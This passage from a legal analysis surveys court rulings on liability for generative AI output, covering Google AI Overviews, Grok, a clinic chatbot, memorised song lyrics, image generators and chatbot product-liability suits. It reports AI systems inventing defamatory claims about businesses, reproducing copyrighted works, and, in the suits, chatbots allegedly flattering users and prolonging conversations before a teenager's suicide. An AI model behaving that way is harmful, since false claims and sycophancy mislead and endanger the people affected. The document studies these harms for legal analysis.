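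Between them, the two overviews linked the publishers to other firms associated with subscription traps. They also contained accusations that the publishers billed people after phone calls that never took place, often changed names to be harder to identify, and failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and did not mention the publishers. The publishers submitted an affidavit denying any connection with the other firms, and Google offered no evidence of one.

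The error resembles version (c) of the Jane Roe example, in which a chatbot merges records about two different women. Google also could not easily blame the user for the accusation, because nobody disputed that autocomplete suggested adding the word for a scam when someone typed the company's name.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then filled in. On 10 February another search still produced an overview with similar main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The overviews later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

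### Why the court attributed the overviews to Google

The judges compared the overviews with an ordinary results page, which shows links and short extracts. The overviews instead gave newly written answers to the user's question, listing the features of the supposed scam and advising readers what to do about it. None of the linked pages had this structure. The judges held Google responsible for the overviews because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

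The judges gave most weight to the fact that the overviews made claims found on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of switching between those firms' names. An ordinary search engine would have been unlikely to list the law firm's article as the leading source for claims about the publishers, because the article was about someone else.

The judges also considered whom else the publishers could sue. The people who wrote the linked pages had not made the false claims, so a court could not order those people to stop. If Google had to act only on obvious infringements, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove. Volokh had made a similar argument about Section 230.

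The argument from wording is far broader than the other two, because even an accurate summary has its own words and structure. This argument alone could make Google responsible for almost everything in an overview. The arguments about invented claims and the missing defendant apply only when the overview contains a claim that its sources do not. All three arguments led to the same result for the link to the other firms.

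Google submitted customer reviews and forum posts with complaints about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name and web address. The judges accepted that some of the accusations might come from such reviews, but held that Google had adopted them because it had used the reviews to write statements that did not appear there in those words. Because the accusations were damaging, Google had the burden of showing that they were true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough.

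This part of the judgment is harsh on a company that summarises other people's pages. The judges noted that a review site does not have to verify its users' complaints until someone reports an infringement. As Leerssen had expected, however, the court did not regard a company that generates text as merely a host, so Google could not rely on the hosting safe harbour for the same complaints once its software had rephrased them.

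### What remains of the notice requirement

Google argued that the 2013 and 2018 rulings protected it until it received notice of an obvious infringement. It considered the publishers' notices inadequate because they didn't explain why most of the statements were false, and Google could not know whether the publishers had dealings with the other firms.

The Munich court thought the reasons for the 2018 ruling did not apply to AI Overviews. Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting their authors. People also don't need overviews to cope with the mass of information online, because a list of links is enough for that. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave no evidence. Autocomplete was a closer comparison, because Google's software composes the suggestions, but the judges saw a difference between suggesting a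 question and giving an answer.

The judges did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. They thought a court might reasonably require notice first, but the publishers had undisputedly given it, by email and through Google's form. The judges refused to limit Google's duty to obvious infringements. After a complaint, Google must at least compare the overview with its sources, which it had not done here.

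A German court could therefore combine direct responsibility for generated text with a duty that begins on notice, much as Volokh proposed for the United States. Comparing an answer with its sources, as the Munich judges expect, is also easier than investigating the facts. An employee could see within minutes that the law firm's article did not mention the publishers. But the comparison would not show whether a customer's complaint about an undelivered magazine was true, and the judgment made Google responsible for those complaints too.

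### Whether users can check the links

Google also argued that the links show readers where the information comes from, so they understand that Google is summarising other people's pages and not vouching for them. At the hearing, it added that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the pages themselves. This fairly describes how a careful person uses an overview, and the links make checking easier than with a chatbot that cites nothing.

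The judges replied that speakers are normally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German press law already protects people from a misleading headline when many readers will see only the front page. An overview can likewise be understood on its own, and the disputed ones contained no warning that they might be unreliable. Users had to click a menu beside the text to open a box with information about the source. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links, and Google itself had argued that overviews were useful.

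The Munich court considered how readers in general would understand the text, so a single cautious reader like the journalist in *Walters* would have helped Google less than that journalist helped OpenAI.

Freedom of expression did not help Google much either. The court classified the statement that the business was known for dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects opinions even when they are exaggerated or unfounded, but this one rested mainly on the false link to the other firms. The judges also gave Google's interest less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. They saw the overview mainly as a commercial service and only secondarily as a contribution to public debate. American AI companies that want courts to treat their output as protected speech could face the same objection.

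### The risk of repetition

Google told the court that its system had revised the text through machine learning and no longer displayed the original. The judges accepted that the disputed overviews were not currently appearing but granted the injunction anyway. Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the infringement, which German law usually requires of an infringer before a court will treat the risk of repetition as over.

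That rule is much older than generative AI and applies equally to newspapers. The judges' other reason was specific to the technology, namely that even by Google's own account, nobody could reliably rule out its algorithms generating the statements again. As with memorised passages, a few harmless answers are little evidence that the system will not repeat a statement.

Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction, but German courts impose such fines only when the company is at fault. If one of the statements reappears, the dispute will probably be about whether Google took adequate precautions. The court would then have to decide how much effort a company must make, which did not matter when the injunction was granted.

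The injunction does not cover everything the publishers wanted. They objected to a claim that they worked with a debt collection company, but the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The publishers therefore had to show that the claim was false, and their affidavit did not mention it. They also wanted the court to prohibit the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that statement, and the court would not prohibit a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. Google has to pay 80 per cent of the court costs and the publishers 10 per cent each.

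The judgment grants interim relief and comes from a court of first instance. In June 2026 a Google spokesperson told Xpert.Digital that the company planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors", not the way overviews generally present web content (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). That description fits the invented links to other firms well, but the court's reasoning about wording and structure would also apply to overviews without such errors.

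### Berlin and the imitation perfumes

On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court took a very different view of the same feature. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), a perfume company complained about answers that named cheaper imitations, or dupes, of its branded scents. A user who asked for "fragrance twins" of a perfume received a list of imitations with links to their sellers. The company objected to both AI Overviews and AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions. It argued that the search engine was using its trade marks to advertise other firms' products.

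A trade mark owner can stop another business from using the mark only if that business controls the use and makes it part of its own commercial communication. In 2010, the CJEU held that Google did not itself use a mark when it let advertisers choose the mark as a keyword, even though they paid Google for this. The Berlin judges took a similar view of the AI answers, reasoning that the search engine had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

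They thought that a reasonably attentive user would see an overview as a new format for search results and would not expect the search engine to write its own content, even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. They also found that the operator did not steer the answer, because its content depended on which published information matched the query. Nothing suggested that the system favoured sites that bought advertising, and the sponsored products above some of the overviews did not change their conclusion.

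This description of the technology is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's. The Munich judges held Google responsible because it alone could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges said the operator had no decisive influence on the content. The Munich court also thought the average user takes the overview as a complete answer, whereas the Berlin court thought the average user understands it as a digest of other people's pages. Neither court had much technical evidence, since both were deciding applications for interim injunctions.

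The two courts' results are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) notes that the courts faced essentially the same question on different facts. The Berlin court found that the answers summarised websites that did compare the imitations with the branded perfumes. The perfume company complained that the search engine had repeated those comparisons, not that it had invented a product or made a comparison absent from those sites.

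The legal claims also differed. A company can damage another's reputation without advertising anything, so the Berlin test for trade mark use does not settle who is responsible for a false accusation. The perfume company expressly excluded from its case any failure by the search engine to act after learning of other people's infringements, so the Berlin judgment leaves open what a search engine must do after a complaint. The company's separate unfair competition claim failed because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete.

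### Rulings from Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm

The Hamburg Regional Court had dealt with a public chatbot post eight months earlier, in LG Hamburg (2025). On 6 August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, answered a user on X with a list of German organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact and stated that a high share of the group's income came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money and, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, relies on private donations.

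The court granted an interim injunction on 23 September without a hearing. The company had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing to show that the claim was true. In a few paragraphs, the court held that the operator of the Grok account is responsible for its posts because it adopts them as its own by presenting them there. The court did not think users would take the posts less seriously because a machine wrote them, since Grok's output presented its statements as based on facts.

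The Hamburg order gives little guidance on systems that retrieve sources. Grok's post named a television news programme and parliamentary reports as its sources, but the court did not examine whether either contained the claim. Removal was also easier in this case because the answer was a public post with a web address, which the order cites, and was still online when the court ruled. The operator could delete it as any host would, although Grok might repeat the claim in reply to someone else.

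A group of doctors used competition law in Frankfurt to challenge a Google AI overview about penis enlargement surgery. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that such claims rest on the concern that people read Google's summary and no longer visit the websites behind it. The Frankfurt Regional Court rejected the application on 10 September 2025 because the overview was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. But PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that the court thought an objectively false overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses. This could help businesses that an overview harms without naming them. A false statement about a type of surgery may drive patients away from many clinics without defaming any of them, whereas the Munich publishers could sue over their reputation because readers could identify them.

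The Higher Regional Court of Hamm considered a case against Aesthetify, a German provider of cosmetic treatments, over answers from the chatbot on its own website. Aesthetify advertises its two managing directors as "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick". Both are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. In April 2025 the chatbot told a user that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to further questions, it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. A consumer association sued for misleading advertising.

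Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody had decided on its answers. It also said its contractor had trained the system only on the company's own website texts and answers to common questions, none of which contained the false titles. On 12 May 2026 the court held that the answers were still Aesthetify's own commercial conduct, as the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains. The judges saw the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers, not as a third party whose mistakes a company might have failed to prevent. They compared it to software that assembles contracts, which the Federal Court of Justice had already attributed to the business offering it.

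After the association's warning, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, instructed it to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a filter that suppresses *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist. The court took these changes as proof that Aesthetify could control the answers. It also reasoned that the company could have taken the same precautions before launch, because patients considering cosmetic treatment would obviously ask about qualifications. Aesthetify would therefore have been liable without prior notice even under the more lenient rules for indirect responsibility.

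That reasoning works for a clinic that gets a small number of predictable questions, but a general search engine cannot prepare an answer about every business in Germany. The filter is also crude, since some of the clinic's current or former doctors are specialists and the chatbot presumably cannot call them that. The Hamm court left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

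### How far the answer departs from its sources

None of these courts adopted a single test for generated text, but most of the results depend more on what the system added than on who runs it. The table separates the two kinds of accusation in the Munich case because they had different origins. It omits the Frankfurt case, where the court found no false statement to attribute to anyone.

| Court | Disputed content | Relation to the sources | Whose content? |
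|---|---|---|---|
| LG München I | Links to firms associated with subscription traps | On none of the linked pages | Google's |
| LG München I | Complaints about service and paid content | Possibly in customer reviews, but reworded | Google's |
| LG Berlin II | Comparisons between branded perfumes and imitations | On the summarised websites | Third parties' |
| LG Hamburg | State funding for Campact | Not examined | The account operator's |
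| Higher Regional Court of Hamm | Specialist titles | Not in the website texts, according to the company | The clinic's |

The invented claims in Munich and the perfume comparisons in Berlin are the clearest examples, and the approach of Henderson and colleagues would lead to much the same results. The Hamburg and Hamm cases are less clear examples because the courts attributed the answers to whoever presented them to the public. That reasoning might have led to the same result even if a source had contained the error.

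The reworded complaints in the Munich case are the hardest to classify. The court there treated the summary of customer reviews as Google's own content. A court that followed the Berlin reasoning could regard a faithful summary as other people's content, and would then consider only what Google did after it received notice. An appeal court that wanted to narrow the Munich judgment could reconsider the ruling on the summary and keep the injunction against the invented links.

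Testing how far an answer departs from its sources is practical because Google knows which pages its system retrieved, and a court can compare them with the answer without understanding the model. The court should compare meaning as well as wording, because a sentence can copy a source exactly and still be false if the system applies it to the wrong company. The test is harder to apply to a chatbot that answers from its parameters alone, since there may be no identifiable source to compare.

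Staying close to the sources helps a company against claims that an answer is false, but not in copyright cases such as *GEMA v. OpenAI*, where the rights holder complains that the system reproduced the original too closely.

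## Court rulings on copyright in models and outputs

Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, so an AI company facing a copyright suit in the United States needs another defence. The nearest equivalent is section 512(c), the safe harbour for hosts that remove infringing material after a complaint. Mass Law Blog's *A Postscript to my AI Series* (2024) found no major AI case in which a plaintiff had alleged a violation of section 512(c). That is unsurprising, because the section provides a defence rather than a right to sue. The more useful question is whether a model provider could meet its conditions.

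### Section 512(c), condition by condition

**Storage at the direction of a user.** Courts have read this condition broadly. In *UMG v. Shelter Capital* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that a video site met it even though the site automatically converted uploads into other formats, because the conversion helped people watch what users had stored. If someone uploads a pirated novel to a custom GPT, OpenAI stores the file much as any host would. But when a model generates a chapter from its parameters, no user has supplied the chapter, and the copying happens before anyone stores the answer. Lin and Guan (2025) likewise argue in *From safe harbours to AI harbours* that generators take an active part in producing output, while the statute was written for passive intermediaries.

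**No knowledge.** In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that this condition concerns knowledge of specific infringing items. A model provider could often meet the condition before anyone complains, because it knows that its models memorise some of their training data but not which user will receive which page. Once a publisher shows that a simple request produces a particular book, the provider has much more specific knowledge, though there is still no infringing file.

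A host must not benefit financially from infringement that it can control. *Viacom* held that control requires "something more" than the power to delete a file, such as substantial influence over what users do. A company that selects the training data and trains the model has much more influence over an answer than YouTube has over an upload, even though it cannot predict the exact words. The financial benefit varies by product. Film characters may be a large part of what attracts subscribers to an image generator, while few people pay for a chatbot to read song lyrics.

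After receiving a takedown notice, a provider can delete a saved conversation and add a filter within hours, and a judge might accept a good filter as disabling access to the copyrighted work. But the provider cannot reliably remove the work from the model without retraining it.

Mass Law Blog points out that a takedown notice typically includes a URL, but data inside a model has none. A copyright owner can provide the URL of a conversation that a user has shared through a public link, but removing that page does not stop the model from producing the same text for someone else.

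A provider has to meet all the conditions, and the first alone excludes text that the model composes. However, the parallel safe harbour for search engines could cover the links below a chatbot's answer. Lin and Guan add that several companies may share responsibility for one output, including the data supplier, the model developer and the business that offers the model to the public. They propose a new "AI harbour" with separate duties for each company, which would require legislation.

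### Song lyrics as copies in the model

GEMA, a German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". It asked the Munich Regional Court I to treat the model itself as an infringing copy. The court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

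GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus and the verses. They used GPT-4 and custom versions of GPT-4o that they had told to act as experts on lyrics. The chatbot did not search the web. Its answers contained invented passages, but large parts of several songs were clearly recognisable.

OpenAI accepted that it had trained the models on the lyrics. It argued that GEMA had provoked the answers, and showed how a user could do this with a thirteen-part riddle. One part asked for six times six as a number, and another for a word meaning "without breath". Joined together, the answers produced lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges thought this helped GEMA, because OpenAI had needed thirteen instructions to assemble a few lines, while GEMA had obtained whole verses by giving the title. They also found the lyrics too long and complex to have been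 reproduced by chance.

The court then considered whether lyrics that a model can reproduce in this way are legally a copy. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". German courts define a copy as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The court held that the model's parameters met this definition because they fixed the lyrics, which a person could read by using a chatbot and a screen.

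OpenAI objected that nobody could identify a separate set of data in the model that contained a particular song. The judges did not think the law required a separate set. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which omits part of the original recording, and to a type of JPEG file that spreads a picture's information across the file. They left open how memorisation works in detail, and considered it irrelevant whether the model was said to store the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, to have parameters that reflected what it had learned.

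The court held that an EU exception for text and data mining did not cover the copies in OpenAI's finished model, because they served no further analysis. The exception allows copies that a developer makes in order to analyse works, and the court accepted that this can include preparing a training dataset. The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

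Takedown rules assume that infringing material is a separate item with an address. This reasoning drops that assumption but does not make removal any easier. The injunction forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models or its answers, and an output filter could fix only the answers. OpenAI asked for six months to comply. The judges refused because GEMA had sent a warning letter on 6 November 2024, more than a year earlier, and OpenAI had said that training a new model took six months. They also noted that OpenAI could buy a licence.

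The judges thus treated retraining as an ordinary response to a complaint about nine songs. Retraining is far more than the DMCA requires of a host, and it would be hard to repeat for every complaint. It would also be hard to verify that the lyrics were gone, since a retrained model might still contain lyrics it does not output. The court said that a copy can exist even when perceiving it requires full access to the parameters.

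The court also found OpenAI at least negligent, because a 2021 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, including an OpenAI researcher, had shown that an earlier OpenAI model memorised training data. American courts would probably not treat such general knowledge of memorisation as enough to end a safe harbour, but in Munich it supported an award of damages. The case has gone to the Higher Regional Court of Munich.

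### Stable Diffusion and the infringing copy

On 4 November 2025, a week before the GEMA judgment, the High Court in London rejected a claim by the photo licensing company Getty Images that Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy. By the end of the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and had dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Stability had by then blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, which gave Getty much of what it could have won on the outputs claim.

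Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which includes importing or dealing in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. The rule clearly covers pirated DVDs. Getty argued that it also covered Stable Diffusion, because creating the model's parameters would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the United Kingdom (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

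Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, as *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) notes, so a model that people download can be one. But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy or have contained one at some time. Getty relied on the copying done during training and had not argued that the parameters stored its photographs. The judge did not think that unlawful copying during training made the finished model an infringing copy.

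The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, her ruling on the application, she called the copyright issue a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that she refused Stability permission to appeal against a narrower finding on trade marks. Hogan Lovells still listed the copyright appeal as pending in May 2026.

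### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the evidence. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* notes that the London court saw nothing like GEMA's near-identical outputs from simple prompts. OpenAI's models were shown to reproduce nine texts, while no one showed that Stable Diffusion's parameters contained any Getty photograph. Both findings can be correct, because a model may memorise some works and not others. In the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, one model had memorised nearly all of a Harry Potter novel and almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, so a court has to ask whether a model contains the particular work in dispute. Popular lyrics are also easier to memorise than most stock photographs, because they are short and appear on many websites.

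The claims also differed. GEMA alleged that OpenAI was making copies, partly on servers in Germany. Getty could sue only over the import of a finished article into the UK, so it had to argue that the model was an "infringing copy" under the statute. The Munich judges could rely on the much broader wording of the EU directive.

The two courts probably still disagree about some of the law. Smith described a model as the product of patterns learned from pictures, while the Munich judges thought such a description irrelevant if the original could be recovered. Smith did not have to rule on a model from which a user can recover the original, so a photographer with good evidence of memorisation could bring that case in London without contradicting her ruling.

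Whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on matters most for models that anyone can download. If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of a novel, then everyone who downloads the model receives a copy of the novel, and a website that stores the model for its developer is hosting infringing material. The old takedown procedure might then work again, because the model file has an address, a user uploaded it, and the website can delete it, although the website would have to delete the whole model to remove one book.

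### Who makes the copy in an answer

An answer that reproduces a song is a copy, whether or not the model is one, and someone has to be responsible for it. OpenAI argued in Munich that the user produces the output by typing the prompt. The court held OpenAI responsible because the company had control over the act. According to the published headnotes, a user can take over that control by provoking an output, but does not do so with a simple request. Cooper and colleagues had suggested dividing responsibility in much the same way.

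Smith reached a similar result in London in the trade mark part of *Getty*. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with imitations of Getty's watermarks. She held Stability, not the users, responsible for them because the company controlled the training data and a user who asks for a news photograph is not asking for a watermark. Getty's success was limited, as CMS notes, to isolated, historic examples.

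Two Chinese courts appeared to disagree about this question in cases concerning Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated pictures on request, using another supplier's model. Users who asked for Ultraman received recognisable pictures of him. The court held that the company had itself infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, and awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

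The company had started to block Ultraman's name during the case, but related words still produced pictures of him. The court ordered it to improve the filter until normal requests about Ultraman no longer produced his image. It refused to order the deletion of training data, because the company had not trained the model. It also criticised the website for lacking a complaint procedure, which Chinese rules on generative AI require. The Guangzhou court treated such a procedure as part of the company's duty of care, whereas under the DMCA handling complaints is a condition for protection from liability.

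In Hangzhou, a website let users upload pictures to train a LoRA, a small add-on to an image model, which other users could then apply. Some users uploaded pictures of Ultraman and published LoRAs that reliably drew him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held in 2024 that these users had infringed directly and that the website had contributed to their infringement. The court found that the website should have noticed the infringement, because the character is famous and the add-ons were easy to see, and that it had not taken reasonable steps. It awarded 30,000 yuan in damages, and an appeal court upheld the decision that December.

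The Guangzhou and Hangzhou courts reached different results mostly because the facts differed. In Guangzhou, the system generated images of Ultraman when the user supplied a name. In Hangzhou, a user had supplied pictures of Ultraman and published the add-on that drew him, so the website was acting partly as a host. The Hangzhou court could therefore apply the older platform rules with little change. It might have ruled differently if the underlying model had drawn Ultraman without an add-on.

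### Answers that retrieve news articles

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites including a local news site, claims that Google's chatbot infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. The company relies on the right that the EU gave press publishers in 2019 over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

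Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records that a Hungarian court referred the case in April 2025 and that the judges heard it on 10 March 2026. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that a statistical system cannot completely rule out reproducing existing text, but said there was no evidence that it had reproduced the articles at issue. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges had not ruled by early December.

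The publisher's example is an odd test case because Gemini's answer included details that weren't in the article. In July 2023 the publisher's website reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user later asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article mentioned no pool, and one of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. The Hungarian court nevertheless described the dispute as being about text "partially identical" to the publisher's website, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, urged the judges to be cautious.

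Advocate General Szpunar would treat a chatbot's use of a retrieved article as reproduction if the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Anyone may still repeat the facts, because the right protects the publisher's investment in the article and does not give it a monopoly on the news.

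Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for the company. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use when they put articles online without a paywall. But Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably does not meet Szpunar's test. The details Gemini invented about an imaginary pool help Google here because they cannot reproduce anyone's article. In a defamation case, the same details would have been the reason for holding Google responsible.

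The Hungarian court also asked about training. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, thought those questions hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. These views therefore give OpenAI only limited help in its Munich appeal, which concerns works that the model memorised.

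Szpunar considers the provider responsible for an infringing answer if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter that use credibly and effectively. The second alternative closely resembles the test that the same court set in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) for when a video host is responsible for films that its users upload. With a chatbot, however, no user has uploaded the article, so if the provider's measures are good enough, the publisher may have nobody to sue for the answers that get past them.

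That would give generators something close to a safe harbour for retrieved text if they try hard enough to prevent copying. It would also be stricter than notice-and-takedown, because they would have to take measures even without a complaint.

### Midjourney, *Cox* and the value of a safe harbour

American courts usually find direct infringement only if the defendant committed some deliberate act of copying. In the *Cablevision* case (2008), a television company let customers record programmes on its servers, and the Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. An AI company can argue that a user who enters a prompt likewise makes the copy. But Cablevision's customer chose a particular programme and received it, whereas the user of a generator may receive a protected character without having named one.

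Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The studios accuse Midjourney of copying their characters and of contributing to copying by its users. Warner says that a request for a "classic comic book superhero battle" produced images of Superman and Batman. Disney and Universal say that they wrote to Midjourney before suing, and that since it can block violence and nudity, it could block their characters too.

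The distinction between direct and contributory infringement became much more important in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about customers who shared pirated music, and Cox had kept many of those customers connected. In 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court held that Cox was not liable for its customers' infringement. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider contributes to infringement only if it intends people to use its service to infringe, and that continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service is suited to little else.

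Before *Cox*, a host that ignored infringement notices risked liability for what its users did, so it had a reason to remove files and qualify for the DMCA's safe harbour. Sony argued that the safe harbour would be pointless if knowledge of infringement no longer led to liability. Justice Thomas answered that the DMCA provides defences and does not itself make anyone liable. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but not with the new rule, which she thought would make the safe harbour obsolete.

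The effect of *Cox* on companies that offer generators depends on who makes the copy. If the company makes it, *Cox* does not protect the company. Section 512(c) does not either, because the infringing material did not come from a user. If the user makes the copy, a company with a general-purpose chatbot can rely on *Cox* and hardly needs a safe harbour. Copyright owners can still sue for vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change, if the company has a financial interest in the infringement and the power to supervise it. But a company that has both may well fail the safe harbour's condition on benefit and control.

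*Cox* therefore gives American AI companies little legal reason to build a takedown procedure to qualify for the section 512(c) safe harbor. It also weakens notices as evidence. Under Volokh's proposal for libel, a company that ignores a specific complaint becomes liable when the falsehood recurs. But a copyright owner who sends Midjourney a list of characters would now have to prove direct infringement, or that the company's response revealed an intent to encourage copying.

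### OpenAI's opt-out for Sora 2

OpenAI nevertheless tried something like a takedown procedure when it launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Film and television characters could appear in users' videos unless the copyright owner objected. OpenAI told studios and talent agencies that it would not accept a blanket opt-out for everything they owned, and offered a form for reporting infringements. Within days the app was full of videos of characters such as Pikachu and SpongeBob.

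OpenAI's procedure let copyright owners make two kinds of complaint. They could report a particular video in the app. This was close to ordinary takedown because the video had an address and a user had chosen to publish it, although OpenAI's own model had made it. Owners could also ask OpenAI to stop generating a particular character, which works more like notice-and-blocking.

Both put the work of finding infringements on the copyright owner. That is reasonable for a host, which cannot know what strangers will upload. OpenAI had less of an excuse, because it had chosen how to train the model and already knew that Pikachu belonged to someone. It also knew how to get permission first, since Sora 2's cameo feature required a living person's consent before users could put that person's likeness in a video.

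The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, replied on 6 October that OpenAI, not rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced on 3 October that owners would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in for likenesses. In late October CODA, a Japanese association of publishers and studios, objected to the principle of an opt-out. It wrote that Japanese copyright law generally requires prior permission, and that Japan has no system that lets a company avoid liability by responding to objections afterwards.

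## Product liability rulings and statutes for chatbots

Copyright owners and defamed people object to particular words in a chatbot's answer. Since October 2024, families have also sued over months of chatbot conversations that they blame for a relative's suicide or mental breakdown. In most of these suits, the families argue that the chatbot is a defective product.

Claimants have practical reasons to plead product liability. Quinn Emanuel notes that a claim about a system's design largely avoids Section 230. A negligence claim can also challenge the design, but strict product liability does not require the claimant to prove what anyone at the company knew, which is a major difficulty in libel cases over chatbot output. It also lets the claimant sue the supplier of a defective component.

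A chatbot company's immunity is weak because its own system composed the words, but the same fact makes product law harder to apply. Courts have mostly refused to treat words as products, as in the mushroom encyclopedia case. Lawyers for the families therefore emphasise ChatGPT's features. Their petition, which led to the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists its memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy (mirroring and affirming users' emotions), tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour.

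### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the most detailed ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Character.AI is an app whose chatbots play characters, including celebrities and fictional figures. Sewell Setzer started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. At the time, the app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds.

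The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Florida's strict liability rule covers products but does not define the term. The Restatement it comes from only gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway found that courts disagreed about whether virtual platforms are products, and she followed those that distinguish the ideas a platform conveys from the platform itself. In one such case, a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product because the claimant alleged that the app had distracted a driver, not that it had conveyed a harmful idea.

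On 21 May 2025 Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia alleged that the app was defectively designed because it did not check users' ages, did not let them report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. She also objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are closer to expression, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects.

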